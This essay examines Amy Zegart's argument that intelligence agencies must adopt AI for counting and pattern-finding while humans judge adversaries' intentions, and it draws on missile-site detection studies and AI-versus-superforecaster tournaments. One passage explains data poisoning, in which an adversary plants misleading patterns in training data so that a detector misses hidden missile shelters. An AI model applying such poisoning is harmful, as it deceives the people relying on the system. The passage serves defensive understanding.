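# Amy Zegart on AI, intelligence analysis and human judgment

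## Who Amy Zegart is and why she thinks intelligence agencies need AI

Amy Zegart is an American political scientist who studies US intelligence agencies and why they fail. She is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University, and associate director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Amy Zegart*, a profile of her, credits her with five books. *Spying Blind* (2007) examines how the CIA and the FBI missed the plot behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022) explains how American intelligence works and how new technology is changing it. In 2020 she served on a task force on technology and intelligence at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization. She has also worked on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises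 the president, and she sits on the board of Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, a defense company. The board seat is relevant because she wants the government to spend more on AI and spread the money among more firms.

Zegart argues that intelligence agencies gather far more information than their staff can read, so software has to do much of the sifting, while people continue to judge what the information means and what foreign leaders intend. She has developed this case in essays, interviews and talks since 2019. AI could do much less in 2019 than it can now, so the date of each statement matters.

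### What an intelligence analyst does

The U.S. Intelligence Community consists of 18 agencies, including the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). Its official public guide, *How the IC Works*, describes a cycle that begins when policymakers decide what they need to know. The agencies then collect information, for example by meeting informants, photographing ports from satellites, intercepting calls and reading foreign newspapers. Specialists translate, decode and organize the results. The material is still considered "raw" intelligence at this stage because nobody has examined it thoroughly.

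After intelligence reports are collected, analysts weigh them against one another, decide how much to believe each one, add what they know about the country or weapon, and write an assessment of what is happening and what it means for the United States. The purpose is to reduce uncertainty for someone who has to make a decision, often the president. For example, collection may produce a clear satellite image of trucks crossing a bridge, but an analyst who judges that the trucks are supplying an offensive may still be wrong.

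Analysts also separate what an adversary can do from what it intends to do. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a Cold War article that the CIA released in 1994, Abbot Smith defined a capability as a course of action that a foreign country could take and that would affect American security if it did. He thought people could be taught a method for listing capabilities, but that predicting which ones a government would use depended partly on divination and luck.

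On September 19, 1962, US intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate of the Soviet arms arriving in Cuba. Its drafters recognized that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage by basing missiles there, but judged that it probably would not, because so large a risk did not fit its past conduct. Photographs taken on October 14 proved them wrong. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, defended its method in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He distinguished things that somebody knows but the analyst does not, such as the number of Soviet bombers, from things that nobody can know yet, such as a decision that foreign leaders have still to make. Collecting more intelligence can settle questions about bombers but helps much less with a decision that has not been made.

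### The lesson of September 11

Zegart came to AI from studying why agencies that see a danger coming still fail to prepare for it. For her research on September 11, she spent five years reading declassified documents and interviewed 75 current and former officials. In *I Spy a Problem*, Zegart (2023) counts 23 occasions when the CIA and the FBI might have penetrated the plot and possibly stopped it.

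The best-known case concerns two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA watched a secret al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia that both men attended. By March it had their full names, and it knew that al-Mihdhar held a US visa and that al-Hazmi had already entered the country. Between 50 and 60 CIA officials had access to this information, but for the next year and a half none of them put the men on the State Department's watchlist or told the FBI. Nineteen days before the attacks, the CIA told the FBI about the two men, who had been living in San Diego under their real names. The FBI gave the search to one of its 56 field offices, at the lowest priority, under an agent who had just finished his first year.

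Zegart blames this more on routine than on individual blunders. The CIA had spent four decades on the Cold War and had no habit of watchlisting terrorists. The FBI rewarded convictions, so it treated the search for two people who had not yet committed a crime as a job for a beginner. She also doesn't think money explains much. Intelligence budgets fell in the 1990s, and the agencies adapted badly to terrorism. By fiscal year 2022 the budget was $89.8 billion, 49 percent above the 2001 level after inflation, and she found the agencies adapting badly to technology. She admits that outsiders can test such claims only roughly, because failures become public while successes often stay secret.

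This history somewhat complicates the case for more AI. The CIA already had the names in the spring of 2000. Software might have flagged them, but somebody would still have had to act on the flag, and by Zegart's own account the agency gave its officers little reason to. Her call for AI therefore partly depends on changing how the agencies are organized, since the software is of limited use otherwise.

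### The five mores

Zegart sums up what has changed since 2001 in a list she calls the "five mores." She went through it in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and at greater length in the 2023 chapter.

The first item on the list is more threats. Zegart told Stanford HAI that for most of history, power and geography kept a country secure. But oceans do not slow down a cyberattack, and the most powerful countries are also exposed because they depend so heavily on networks. So American agencies have to watch weak states and non-state groups as well as Russia and China.

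Zegart also points to the growth of data. In 2021 she said that the amount of data on Earth was doubling every 24 months, a rate that would multiply it by 32 in a decade. By 2023 she was attributing the figure to what "some estimate." It is a loose guide to an analyst's workload, since much of the world's data is of no interest to any spy agency. Her example of a soldier in the Middle East is more informative. In 2020, worried by the flow of classified email, he counted the messages he received and reached 10,000 in 120 days, or more than 80 a day.

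In 1964, Kent was already describing more reports than any one person could read. The agencies coped by dividing the reading among many people, which works as long as the staff can grow with the volume. No hiring plan would keep up with a volume that doubles every two years. This is the plainest reason Zegart gives for wanting AI, which she called in 2021 the key to using publicly available information at all.

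Zegart illustrates "more speed" by comparing how long presidents have had to make decisions in a crisis. In 1962 President Kennedy had 13 days to deliberate in secret after spy planes found the missiles in Cuba. On September 11, 2001, President Bush had 13 hours to weigh who was responsible and how the country would respond. "Today," she said in the 2021 interview, "decision time could be 13 minutes or less." Two years later she said it could be "thirteen minutes or thirteen seconds," or already too late.

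The three periods in Zegart's comparison measure different things. Kennedy's 13 days ran to the end of the crisis. Bush's 13 hours ran only to the evening address in which he announced America's response, and the bombing of Afghanistan began almost four weeks later. The 13 minutes belong to no particular event. In 2023 Zegart linked them to the breach of the software company SolarWinds, in which Russian hackers were inside government and corporate networks for more than a year before anybody noticed. A faster briefing would not have fixed that failure to detect them. Zegart also sees danger in haste. In December 2016 a false news story reported an Israeli nuclear threat, and Pakistan's defense minister responded on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Checking sources and considering other explanations takes time, and AI helps only if it saves more time than people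 need to check its work.

The fourth item is more decision makers. Intelligence reports used to go to officials with security clearances, but Zegart says that voters facing foreign propaganda, technology companies, and the private owners of power grids and banks now need them too. To serve these people, agencies have to publish, which she calls "an unnatural act" for organizations used to secrecy. She reported some progress by 2023. The NSA had begun issuing joint public warnings about cyber threats in 2021, and the CIA had started a podcast.

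Last, the agencies have more competitors. In July 2020 a fire broke out at what Iran described as an industrial shed. Within hours two private researchers, working separately with a computer and an internet connection, had identified the building as part of Iran's main uranium enrichment site at Natanz. In 2021 a research center in California found more than 200 new missile silos in China on commercial satellite images. Amateurs also make serious mistakes. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, Reddit users named two "suspects" who turned out to be innocent. Even skilled researchers can't learn everything from images. Zegart wrote that the satellite images revealed the silos but could not show what China's leaders intended to do with them, and for that she still wanted human spies and intercepted messages.

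Only some of these five pressures are reasons to use AI. The amount of data is a direct reason, and speed is a partial one. Competition is also a reason, since rivals can use the same tools on the same public material. A longer list of threats and a wider readership call more for new expertise and looser secrecy rules, which AI can't provide.

### Adapt or fail

Zegart had already reached this conclusion in 2019, when she and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, published the essay *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms: Why U.S. Intelligence Agencies Must Adapt or Fail* (2019) in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. She later reused the main title for the book. Zegart and Morell praised the agencies' record against terrorism since 2001 but argued that the first breakdown of a new era had already happened. Russia's campaign to influence American voters through social media was well under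 way by 2014, and the agencies took at least two years to realize that it was aimed at the United States. The campaign reached more than 120 million Americans. When two senior officials publicly accused Russia of interference in October 2016, their statement did not mention social media.

It is a strong example, but it doesn't only show technological backwardness. Zegart and Morell accept that the agencies had good reason not to aim their collection systems at social media inside the United States. An agency that respects such limits will miss some things that better software could find.

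The opening of that essay lists AI with biotechnology and quantum computing among the technologies that were helping adversaries and eroding America's own advantages. *In the Deepfake Era, Counterterrorism Is Harder*, Zegart's September 2019 essay for *The Atlantic*, republished by the government-technology news site Nextgov, tied the argument to her earlier research. She wrote that the agencies had reformed only after the shock of 2001 and now had to reinvent themselves again.

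Zegart was one of 12 commissioners on the CSIS task force that published *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* in January 2021. The task force judged the agencies "flatly behind the technology curve" and mainly blamed a culture that resisted change and avoided risk. Zegart had found much the same in the CIA and FBI of the 1990s. Four companies paid for the work, including the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, and such firms gain when agencies buy more technology. The diagnosis does not depend on these funders, but they were unlikely to object to it.

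By March 2021, AI had become central to her argument. In *The Moment of Reckoning*, a policy brief for Stanford, Zegart (2021) warned that the agencies risked failure if they could not adopt AI and other emerging technologies. They could lose "decision advantage," the ability to understand events sooner and better than an adversary and so to decide better. The AI she described then was mostly pattern-recognition software, good at tasks such as counting trucks in satellite images, and she expected it to augment analysts, not replace them.

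"Adapt or fail" is hard to test as a prediction because Zegart sets no deadline and does not say how much adaptation would be enough. Agencies she considered slow publicly warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and in 2023 she counted that as a success. She said they succeeded because they had changed one old habit and released intelligence to the world. That fits her theory, but it also suggests that an agency can lag in technology and still get a major question right.

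### A separate agency for open sources

Her boldest organizational proposal is a new agency for open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly or commercially available information such as social media posts and commercial satellite images. She thinks it should be separate because "secret agencies will always favor secrets," as she told the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* the month before her 2022 book appeared. She compared the idea to air power, which in her view got proper attention only once the Air Force became a separate service. An agency working with unclassified material could also hire engineers without waiting months or years for security clearances, open offices in cities where they already live, and test new AI tools before passing them to the agencies that handle secrets.

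She came reluctantly to the idea of a separate open-source agency, because adding an agency makes coordination harder. The idea has not won general agreement. The CSIS commissioners considered it in 2021, could not reach a consensus, and recommended a study. Specialists debated it again in June 2024 at a meeting recorded in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2024). William Usher, a retired CIA analyst, argued that a separate agency was the surest way to secure money and a voice for open-source work. Emily Harding of CSIS replied that creating one would be disruptive and that it would be no more likely than the existing offices to get adequate resources or authority. The official strategy for 2024 to 2026 was closer to Harding's view. It called open-source intelligence the discipline "of first resort" but left the work spread across the existing agencies, with the CIA director overseeing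 it.

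## Dividing the work between machines and analysts

Zegart says software should match patterns and count things, because it does both faster than people, and analysts should use the time saved to work out what the patterns mean. In 2021 she told Stanford HAI that satellites and algorithms are good at counting the trucks on a bridge but "can't tell you what those trucks mean." She calls this division of work augmentation. Intelligence officers also speak of human-machine teaming, which adds rules for how people and software check each other's work.

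Zegart has made a stronger and a weaker claim about which work needs human analysts. In her March 2021 brief, she wrote that "only humans" can do higher-level thinking such as considering alternative hypotheses. Less than a year later, she told the Combating Terrorism Center that machines cannot work out Kim Jong-un's intentions "nearly as well as humans." The first claim would be false if even one program could do such thinking at all. The second is easier to defend, though it needs checking again whenever the software improves.

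A 2020 essay on AI in war from Brookings, a Washington research organization, gives an economic reason for such a rule. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which makes human judgment more valuable because decisions need both. According to the essay, adversaries are likely to respond by attacking judgment, for example with disinformation.

### The truck count

Zegart's main evidence in March 2021 was a Stanford study in which an algorithm counted trucks crossing from China to North Korea on hundreds of satellite images. She reported that the algorithm was as accurate as an experienced imagery analyst and 225 times faster.

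She did not name the study. It is very probably the one Allison Puccioni, a former Army imagery analyst, presented in CISAC's *Remote Sensing for Environmental Security in North Korea* (2021). CISAC is Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, where Zegart was a senior fellow. Puccioni's team and the company Orbital Insight used software to count the trucks at each end of the Sino-Korean Friendship Bridge in more than 300 images from the previous five years. North Korea lets outsiders see little of its economy, so the team used the truck counts as a measure of trade. The counts peaked each November and fell sharply in 2020, when the pandemic restricted traffic, although as many as 30 trucks appeared that June.

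CISAC's summary of the project includes neither the speed figure nor the accuracy comparison, so it does not show how many analysts the software was compared with, or whether "the same accuracy" meant matching an analyst's count or a known true count.

People had to interpret both before and after the software counted the trucks. First, someone had to decide to treat trucks near a bridge as a sign of trade, even though some may be empty. Later, someone who knew about the pandemic had to explain the drop in the count.

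Other Stanford projects divided the work similarly. Defense One (2021) reported that CISAC analysts used Orbital Insight's software to count vehicles in 84 images of Iran's Natanz site, where a new assembly hall was being built after the 2020 explosion. They dated the start of construction to between August 30 and September 14, 2020, and found nine times as many vehicles over the next three months. Another Defense One (2021) report described software that sorted the land around a mine at Pyongsan, North Korea, into types and used the label "other" for land it could not classify. Between 2017 and 2020, vegetation shrank by 20 percent while "other" grew almost fourfold. The researcher thought the mine and its waste had probably expanded, but warned that lost vegetation does not always mean that.

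### Searching for missile sites

Zegart also regularly uses the example of searching China's huge territory for surface-to-air missile sites. She says an algorithm can reduce the number of suspected sites that analysts have to examine.

A hypothetical example shows how much work would remain. Suppose an agency divides its satellite images into 1,000,000 tiles, and 100 of them contain a missile site. Its detector catches 99 percent of the sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other tiles.

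| | Tiles | Tiles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real missile site | 100 | 99 |
| No missile site | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

The detector shrinks the search about a hundredfold, but analysts still have to check every flagged tile because only about 1 percent of them contain a site. At a minute per tile, that takes 168 hours, compared with almost 16,700 for the whole set. A detector that caught every real site would find only one more. Reducing the share of empty tiles wrongly flagged from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would help much more, because analysts would then have about 1,100 tiles to check and 9 percent of them would contain a site.

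A real search produced similar proportions. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on fewer than 100 Chinese missile sites. They ran it over about 88,600 square kilometers of southeastern China, divided into 19.7 million overlapping tiles. The network flagged about 9,300 tiles, and a second program grouped neighboring flags into about 2,100 candidate locations. The candidates included 15 of the 16 real sites in the area, so about 0.7 percent of the candidates were real.

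Four novices checked the candidates in an average of 42 minutes. Three people with moderate experience, searching an equal area by eye, averaged 57 hours, or 81 times as long. Both groups scored about 90 percent on a measure that penalizes missed sites and false alarms alike. The 81-fold saving excludes computer time, which was about 23 hours to prepare and train the network and 13 more to process the images.

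Everyone who used the software missed the same site. The network had detected it with near certainty, but the grouping program discarded isolated detections as probable errors, so the site never reached the list of candidates. Someone checking all 9,300 flagged tiles would have seen its tile. Agencies that divide the work this way therefore also need people to search some of the tiles that the software rejects.

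The search also turned up a site near the Taiwan Strait with an unusual semicircular layout facing Taiwan. Marcum and colleagues concluded it was very likely built for long-range missiles defending the airspace over the strait. The software put the site on the list, but the explanation came from people who understood why it mattered that the layout faced Taiwan.

The time software saves depends on the task. Stanford HAI estimated that, as of 2024, an analyst could review only about 100 square kilometers of each day's satellite imagery. The people who searched southeastern China by eye covered more than 1,500 square kilometers an hour, presumably because they were looking for one large, distinctive shape.

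In her 2021 brief, Zegart also suggested using AI to map networks of people. Such a map could help an intelligence officer see who knows whom and who might be worth recruiting as a source. It might show, for instance, that a ministry driver often calls a missile engineer. An analyst can check a truck count by recounting the trucks in the photograph, but it is harder to check what frequent calls mean. They might reflect friendship, business or a family quarrel, and even if the officer knew which, he or she still wouldn't know whether the driver would agree to spy.

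### Red cells and the hunt for bin Laden

The CSIS task force on which Zegart served proposed a more ambitious use of AI. "Red cells", teams that challenge their own side's conclusions, would use only AI and open sources and would compete with analysts who use secrets. In the example Zegart gave Stanford HAI, an analyst relies on clandestine sources to judge what Russia is doing, and the red cell looks for faults in that judgment or offers a different one. She thought the competition would expose analysts' assumptions by raising information and hypotheses they had not considered.

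This is hard to reconcile with her claim, made the same year, that only humans can consider alternative hypotheses. Her description implies that the software helps to suggest hypotheses, which is part of the work she reserved for people. The two statements would be consistent if the software only found material and the people in the red cell did all the thinking.

A red cell is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the analysts it challenges, and using different sources helps with that. But if both teams relied on the same AI model, they might share its errors and take their agreement as confirmation.

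The search for Osama bin Laden is Zegart's best example of what she values in human judgment. She told the Combating Terrorism Center that analysts had assumed he was hiding in the countryside, probably in the mountains, with many guards and without his family. Each assumption was reasonable, but all of them were wrong. The analysts had to discard them before they could find him, and Zegart calls their ability to do so "the hero of the story." Software built to look for a heavily guarded mountain hideout would have searched the wrong places, even if it worked faster than the analysts.

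Her 2022 book tells this story at length and describes the cognitive biases that make such changes of mind difficult. In the interview she singled out confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. More data can make this bias worse, because an analyst with a favorite theory has more reports to choose from.

Zegart included the bin Laden case partly because her earlier research had concentrated on failures. The case shows that analysts can abandon a mistaken view, but one success does not show how often they do so in time. She grants that it "doesn't always work." A fair test of her rule would compare software with analysts' usual judgment, but the bin Laden hunt was exceptional.

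### What slows adoption

Zegart, like the CSIS task force, blames culture more than technology. Agencies promote officials for doing certain things in certain ways, and find it hard to move away from satellites that cost billions. She quoted a former officer's joke that information costing a trillion dollars must be worth a trillion dollars. In 2023 she wrote that a "culture of secrecy" would keep strangling the adoption of commercial tools as long as open-source work stayed inside secret agencies.

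Buying the tools is also difficult. AI start-ups told Zegart that the Pentagon, which runs several of the intelligence agencies, paid too little and took too long. She said "fast" means a decade to the Pentagon, a year to a venture capitalist and a month to Silicon Valley. She also didn't think all the existing money was well spent. Some buyers treated AI as "magic fairy dust," without knowing when it works or what its risks are.

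Software also needs data it can read. Zegart has said that agencies need structured data, but other writers have described the problem more fully. In a 2018 article for NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, practitioners complained that intelligence data came in too many formats and sat in too many disconnected systems, with no agreed vocabulary. They recommended machine learning as part of the solution. But an algorithm cannot match one agency's intercepted call to another agency's photograph if it can reach only one of them. Connecting 18 agencies' systems is a large job, and it conflicts with the habit of restricting information to people with a "need to know." Zegart accepts that there are good reasons for that habit, although it also hampered the tracking of al-Qaeda suspects before September 11.

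### What agencies use AI for in 2026

Wayne McCool, a former senior intelligence official, told a University of Virginia conference in April that much of the Intelligence Community has used AI for years to automate tasks such as map-making and to help analysts digest large amounts of data (NSDPI, *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI*, 2026). His account closely matches the division of labor that Zegart described in 2021.

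Other accounts describe a larger role for AI. Vogel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, writes that agencies are using or considering AI at every level, from tactical to strategic analysis. Keenan, in *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis*, reports that the CIA plans to build AI assistants into its analysts' software to help them draft judgments and test conclusions. He adds that the agency has run hundreds of AI projects and produced at least one intelligence product with AI's help. Keenan's account is secondhand and appeared on a blog, so it deserves less weight than McCool's. If it is right, AI is moving into work that should be left to people under Zegart's rule.

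*Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, sets out a three-phase plan for closer teamwork between analysts and machines. Agencies would change people's roles, AI tools and data systems together. They would collect intelligence, analyze it and deliver it to policymakers at the same time, instead of one step after another as in the traditional cycle.

The speakers in Virginia disagreed about how well AI suits this work. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame worried that models favor speed and recent information, whereas the lesson of the Iraq intelligence failure was to state gaps in knowledge and levels of confidence. McCool thought AI could help with confidence levels if experts integrated it properly. Bruce Frost of the AI company Rhombus Power said it is usually better to build a model for intelligence from scratch than to convert a commercial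 one. His company may gain from that advice, but if he is right, quickly buying some of the commercial tools Zegart wants agencies to adopt will not be enough.

### Whether analysts still need the routine work

One objection to Zegart's rule is that routine work may be how people learn to judge. Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, make this argument about professions in general. Junior staff used to learn by doing basic analysis, getting feedback from more experienced colleagues and seeing how decisions turned out. AI now does much of that analysis in minutes, so an organization that uses it to save labor can later run short of experts. In the paper's hypothetical example, a student uses AI to write a vaccination plan for a place with unreliable electricity and refrigeration. The plan looks sound, but a person who had worked there would see at once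 that it would fail.

The missile-site search offers some support. With the software, novices matched people who had an average of about 700 hours' experience with such images. But two experts, each with at least 1,000 hours' experience, did better using the same software. Each found 15 of the 16 sites with no false alarms, while the novices found between 11 and 15. The comparison is small, and one of the experts was a co-author of the study who had prepared the training material. Still, experience seems to have helped even after the software had done most of the searching.

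A defender of Zegart could reply that not all routine work teaches much. The three-hundredth truck count probably adds little to what an analyst knows about North Korean trade. Agencies could also keep the routine work that does teach. New analysts could search some images by hand before seeing the software's answers, then go over the differences with senior colleagues. That would take some of the time AI saves. Turekian and colleagues argue from experience in technology, universities and diplomacy and do not measure any loss of skill, so the size of the problem inside intelligence agencies remains unknown.

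### When software interprets too

The other objection is that AI can now do more than count. Zegart formed her rule when the relevant software mostly recognized patterns. A July 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes analysts using AI to quickly carry out and record every step of their work, including comparing alternative hypotheses and weighing the biases of sources. Her 2021 brief reserved those kinds of thinking for humans.

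Zegart's defenders can answer that producing an interpretation is different from producing a good one. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that generative AI models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may give them too much weight because they sound authoritative. Somebody still has to decide which explanation to believe. This reply supports the weaker version of her rule, that people judge better, for as long as that remains true, but it doesn't justify the word "only" in her rule.

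In September 2026 the same journal published *AI and Expertise*, a broader view of the question by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin. Martin describes all intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so they rely on intelligence officers to gather information and interpret it. On this view, an analyst who hands some interpretation to software is doing what presidents have long done with analysts. But a president can ask an analyst how she reached a conclusion and expect a usable answer. McAuliffe told the Virginia conference that no AI system, public or private, could yet explain its reasoning well enough to justify confidence in its conclusions.

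AI's interpretations also take more work to check than its counts. An analyst can verify a truck count by looking at the photograph. To verify a claim about why the trucks are there, she has to go back to the sources and consider other explanations, which is most of the work of interpreting the evidence herself. AI is therefore likely to save analysts less time on interpretation than on counting, unless they accept its conclusions unchecked.

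## Why algorithms struggle to estimate an adversary's intentions

Interpretation is hardest when it concerns what a foreign leader plans to do. In early 2022, Zegart gave the Combating Terrorism Center the example of North Korea. An algorithm can find the missile sites, which are physical objects that look much alike, freeing analysts to ask what Kim Jong-un means to do with them. His plans are harder to estimate because only he and a few advisers may know them, and he may not have decided.

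In several interviews, Zegart has given three reasons why software is bad at estimating an adversary's intentions: much of the evidence is hard to count, analysts are often asked about breaks with the past, and adversaries hide their plans and plant false evidence. Human analysts face these difficulties too, so they don't by themselves show that people do the job better.

### Things that can be counted

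In November 2023 Zegart told Stanford HAI that intelligence agencies have two problems with AI, too little of it and too much, and that the second gets less attention than it should. She said relying on AI can lead analysts "to count too much on things that can be counted." She listed some things that are hard to count, such as an army's morale, how corrupt a regime is and a leader's mood on a given day.

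Analysts can overlook evidence of an adversary's intentions even when their software makes no mistakes. Suppose an analyst receives an exact count of the tanks near a border every morning, and about once a month a vague report that their crews have not been paid. The tank count will appear in every briefing. The report about wages may matter more to whether the army will fight, but it is easier to leave out.

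Intelligence agencies were inferring adversaries' intentions from their weapons long before AI let them count more weapons. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who once did intelligence work in the Israeli military, studied how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. Her 2013 study, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, used 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and strongly supported what she calls selective attention, meaning that different observers notice different evidence. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* about her later book, leaders rely on "vivid" information such as private meetings, while intelligence analysts focus on factors such as military capability.

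Zegart's claim also rested on what software could read in 2023. She said that AI relies on data and that "the more quantifiable the data, the better." Language models now work directly on speeches, cables and transcribed phone calls. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, NSA software identifies speakers and translates in more than 90 languages, which helps analysts find the relevant ones among millions of intercepted communications. A model could score each of 10,000 soldiers' messages for signs of low morale, which no team of analysts would have time to do.

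But the score would measure the messages, and soldiers who suspect someone is listening may hide how they feel. Corrupt officials try to leave no records. Scores like these make Zegart's warning more relevant, because a morale rating of 6.2 out of 10 can look as reliable as a tank count even though the evidence for it is much weaker.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks that what can't be counted matters less than people suppose. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that human forecasters often use judgment because analysis would take them too long, and that AI is fast enough to do it. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He has a commercial interest in this view, but it is plausible for subjects with long public records, though a leader's mood leaves much less of a record.

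### Breaks with the past

In the same 2023 interview, Zegart said that AI tools "are good if the future looks like the past" and not much help otherwise. Analysts often have to look for what she calls discontinuous change, a break with the past such as a surprise attack or the sudden collapse of a regime. Software that learns from examples does best on cases similar to those examples, and surprise attacks are rare and unlike one another.

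Human analysts also rely on precedent, which misled the drafters of the 1962 estimate on Cuba. An article in Lawfare suggests that AI would have improved the intelligence in that crisis and might have predicted Soviet actions better. It notes that the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. Faster processing of reports might well have corrected the count. Better prediction of Soviet actions is more doubtful, since a model trained on Soviet behavior up to 1962 would have learned from the same precedents as the analysts.

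Hamas had attacked Israel a month before Zegart gave the interview, and she had just published an essay called *Israel's Intelligence Disaster*. The attack came as a surprise even though Israel had both experienced analysts and advanced technology.

AI itself has produced a break with the past that neither people nor machines predicted. The blogger Scott Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's AI. Events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in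 20, but these forecasters have been wrong in the same direction year after year. This supports Zegart's view that AI handles sudden change badly, but gives no reason to think that people handle it better.

### Hidden plans and false evidence

Zegart told Stanford HAI in 2021 that "you need humans to figure out the wishes, intentions, and desires of others." She said human intelligence, which comes from spies and informants, would always be important. She imagined a new routine in which agencies use open sources to find the important questions, then send human sources to investigate further.

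If Kim explains his plans to three generals in a room without phones, neither an algorithm nor a human analyst can discover them unless one of the generals talks. If one does, the report can be given to both. The secrecy of intentions is therefore a strong argument for using spies, but a weaker one for leaving the analysis to people.

New technologies are also making it far harder to gather intelligence from human sources, according to the introduction to Zegart's interview with Foreign Affairs (2023). An officer traveling under a false name, for example, now has to get past facial recognition cameras and fingerprint checks at borders.

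Zegart expects adversaries to corrupt evidence as well as hide it. "Wherever there's information, there's going to be deception," she said in 2021, adding that more powerful data would attract more attacks. She wanted intelligence agencies to become a "verifier of last resort" and to employ experts on data poisoning. An adversary poisons data by planting misleading examples in a model's training data so that the model later makes the mistakes the adversary wants. For instance, it might spend years painting a pattern on the roofs of ordinary warehouses, until an American detector learns to associate the pattern with harmless buildings. It could then paint the same pattern on shelters for missile launchers.

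People fall for planted evidence too. Elieson (2026) recalls in *The Enduring Nature of Intelligence*, a US Army War College article, how George Washington used bread ovens to deceive the British. The ovens, built in New Jersey in 1781, suggested that his forces would stay to attack New York, when they were about to march to Virginia. A British spy could have counted the ovens correctly and still misjudged Washington's plans.

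An article from JISS, an Israeli think tank, proposes that decision makers stop asking analysts to explain intent, because adversaries want them to believe plausible stories. It suggests they ask instead which observable commitments support a judgment and what evidence would change it. Software is well suited to this because it can watch for such commitments day and night, but the same commitment may fit several plans. An army massing for a bluff looks much like one massing for an invasion until quite late, and a president deciding whether to offer concessions needs to know which it is.

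### Tests against human forecasters

Zegart says machines can't read Kim's intentions "nearly as well as humans." Forecasting tournaments come closest to testing that comparison. People and AI systems give probabilities for the same future events, and the organizers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has two kinds of questions. Software generates dataset questions from regularly updated records, including stock prices and a database of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. The institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. It uses the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A 70 percent forecast for an event that happens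 scores 0.09, and lower scores are better.

In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101 and the superforecasters at 0.081, where lower is better. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute reported that this had probably happened, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

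The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself says its estimate grows less reliable with time. Second, the market questions come with the current market price, which is itself a kind of group forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. An analyst asking about Kim's private plans would often have no such price to start from.

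Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of the old baseline by testing AI against people who are still competing. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of 10 professional forecasters with a team of the 10 best AI bots. The table shows the bot team's score against the professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
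|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to show that either side was better (p = 0.935). But four of the ten human professionals were ahead of every bot. For the first time, a bot won the summer's Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to humans and bots, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

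The organizers of these tournaments don't ask directly about intentions, because they need outcomes they can check. They could ask whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon by June, but not what Kim hopes to gain from a test. A forecaster may do well on the first question by looking at how often North Korea has tested weapons before, without any idea of Kim's reasons.

Policymakers often need the reasons because they hope to change what happens. They might ask whether Kim would still go ahead with a test if the United States canceled a military exercise. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters, though they had no up-to-date measurement.

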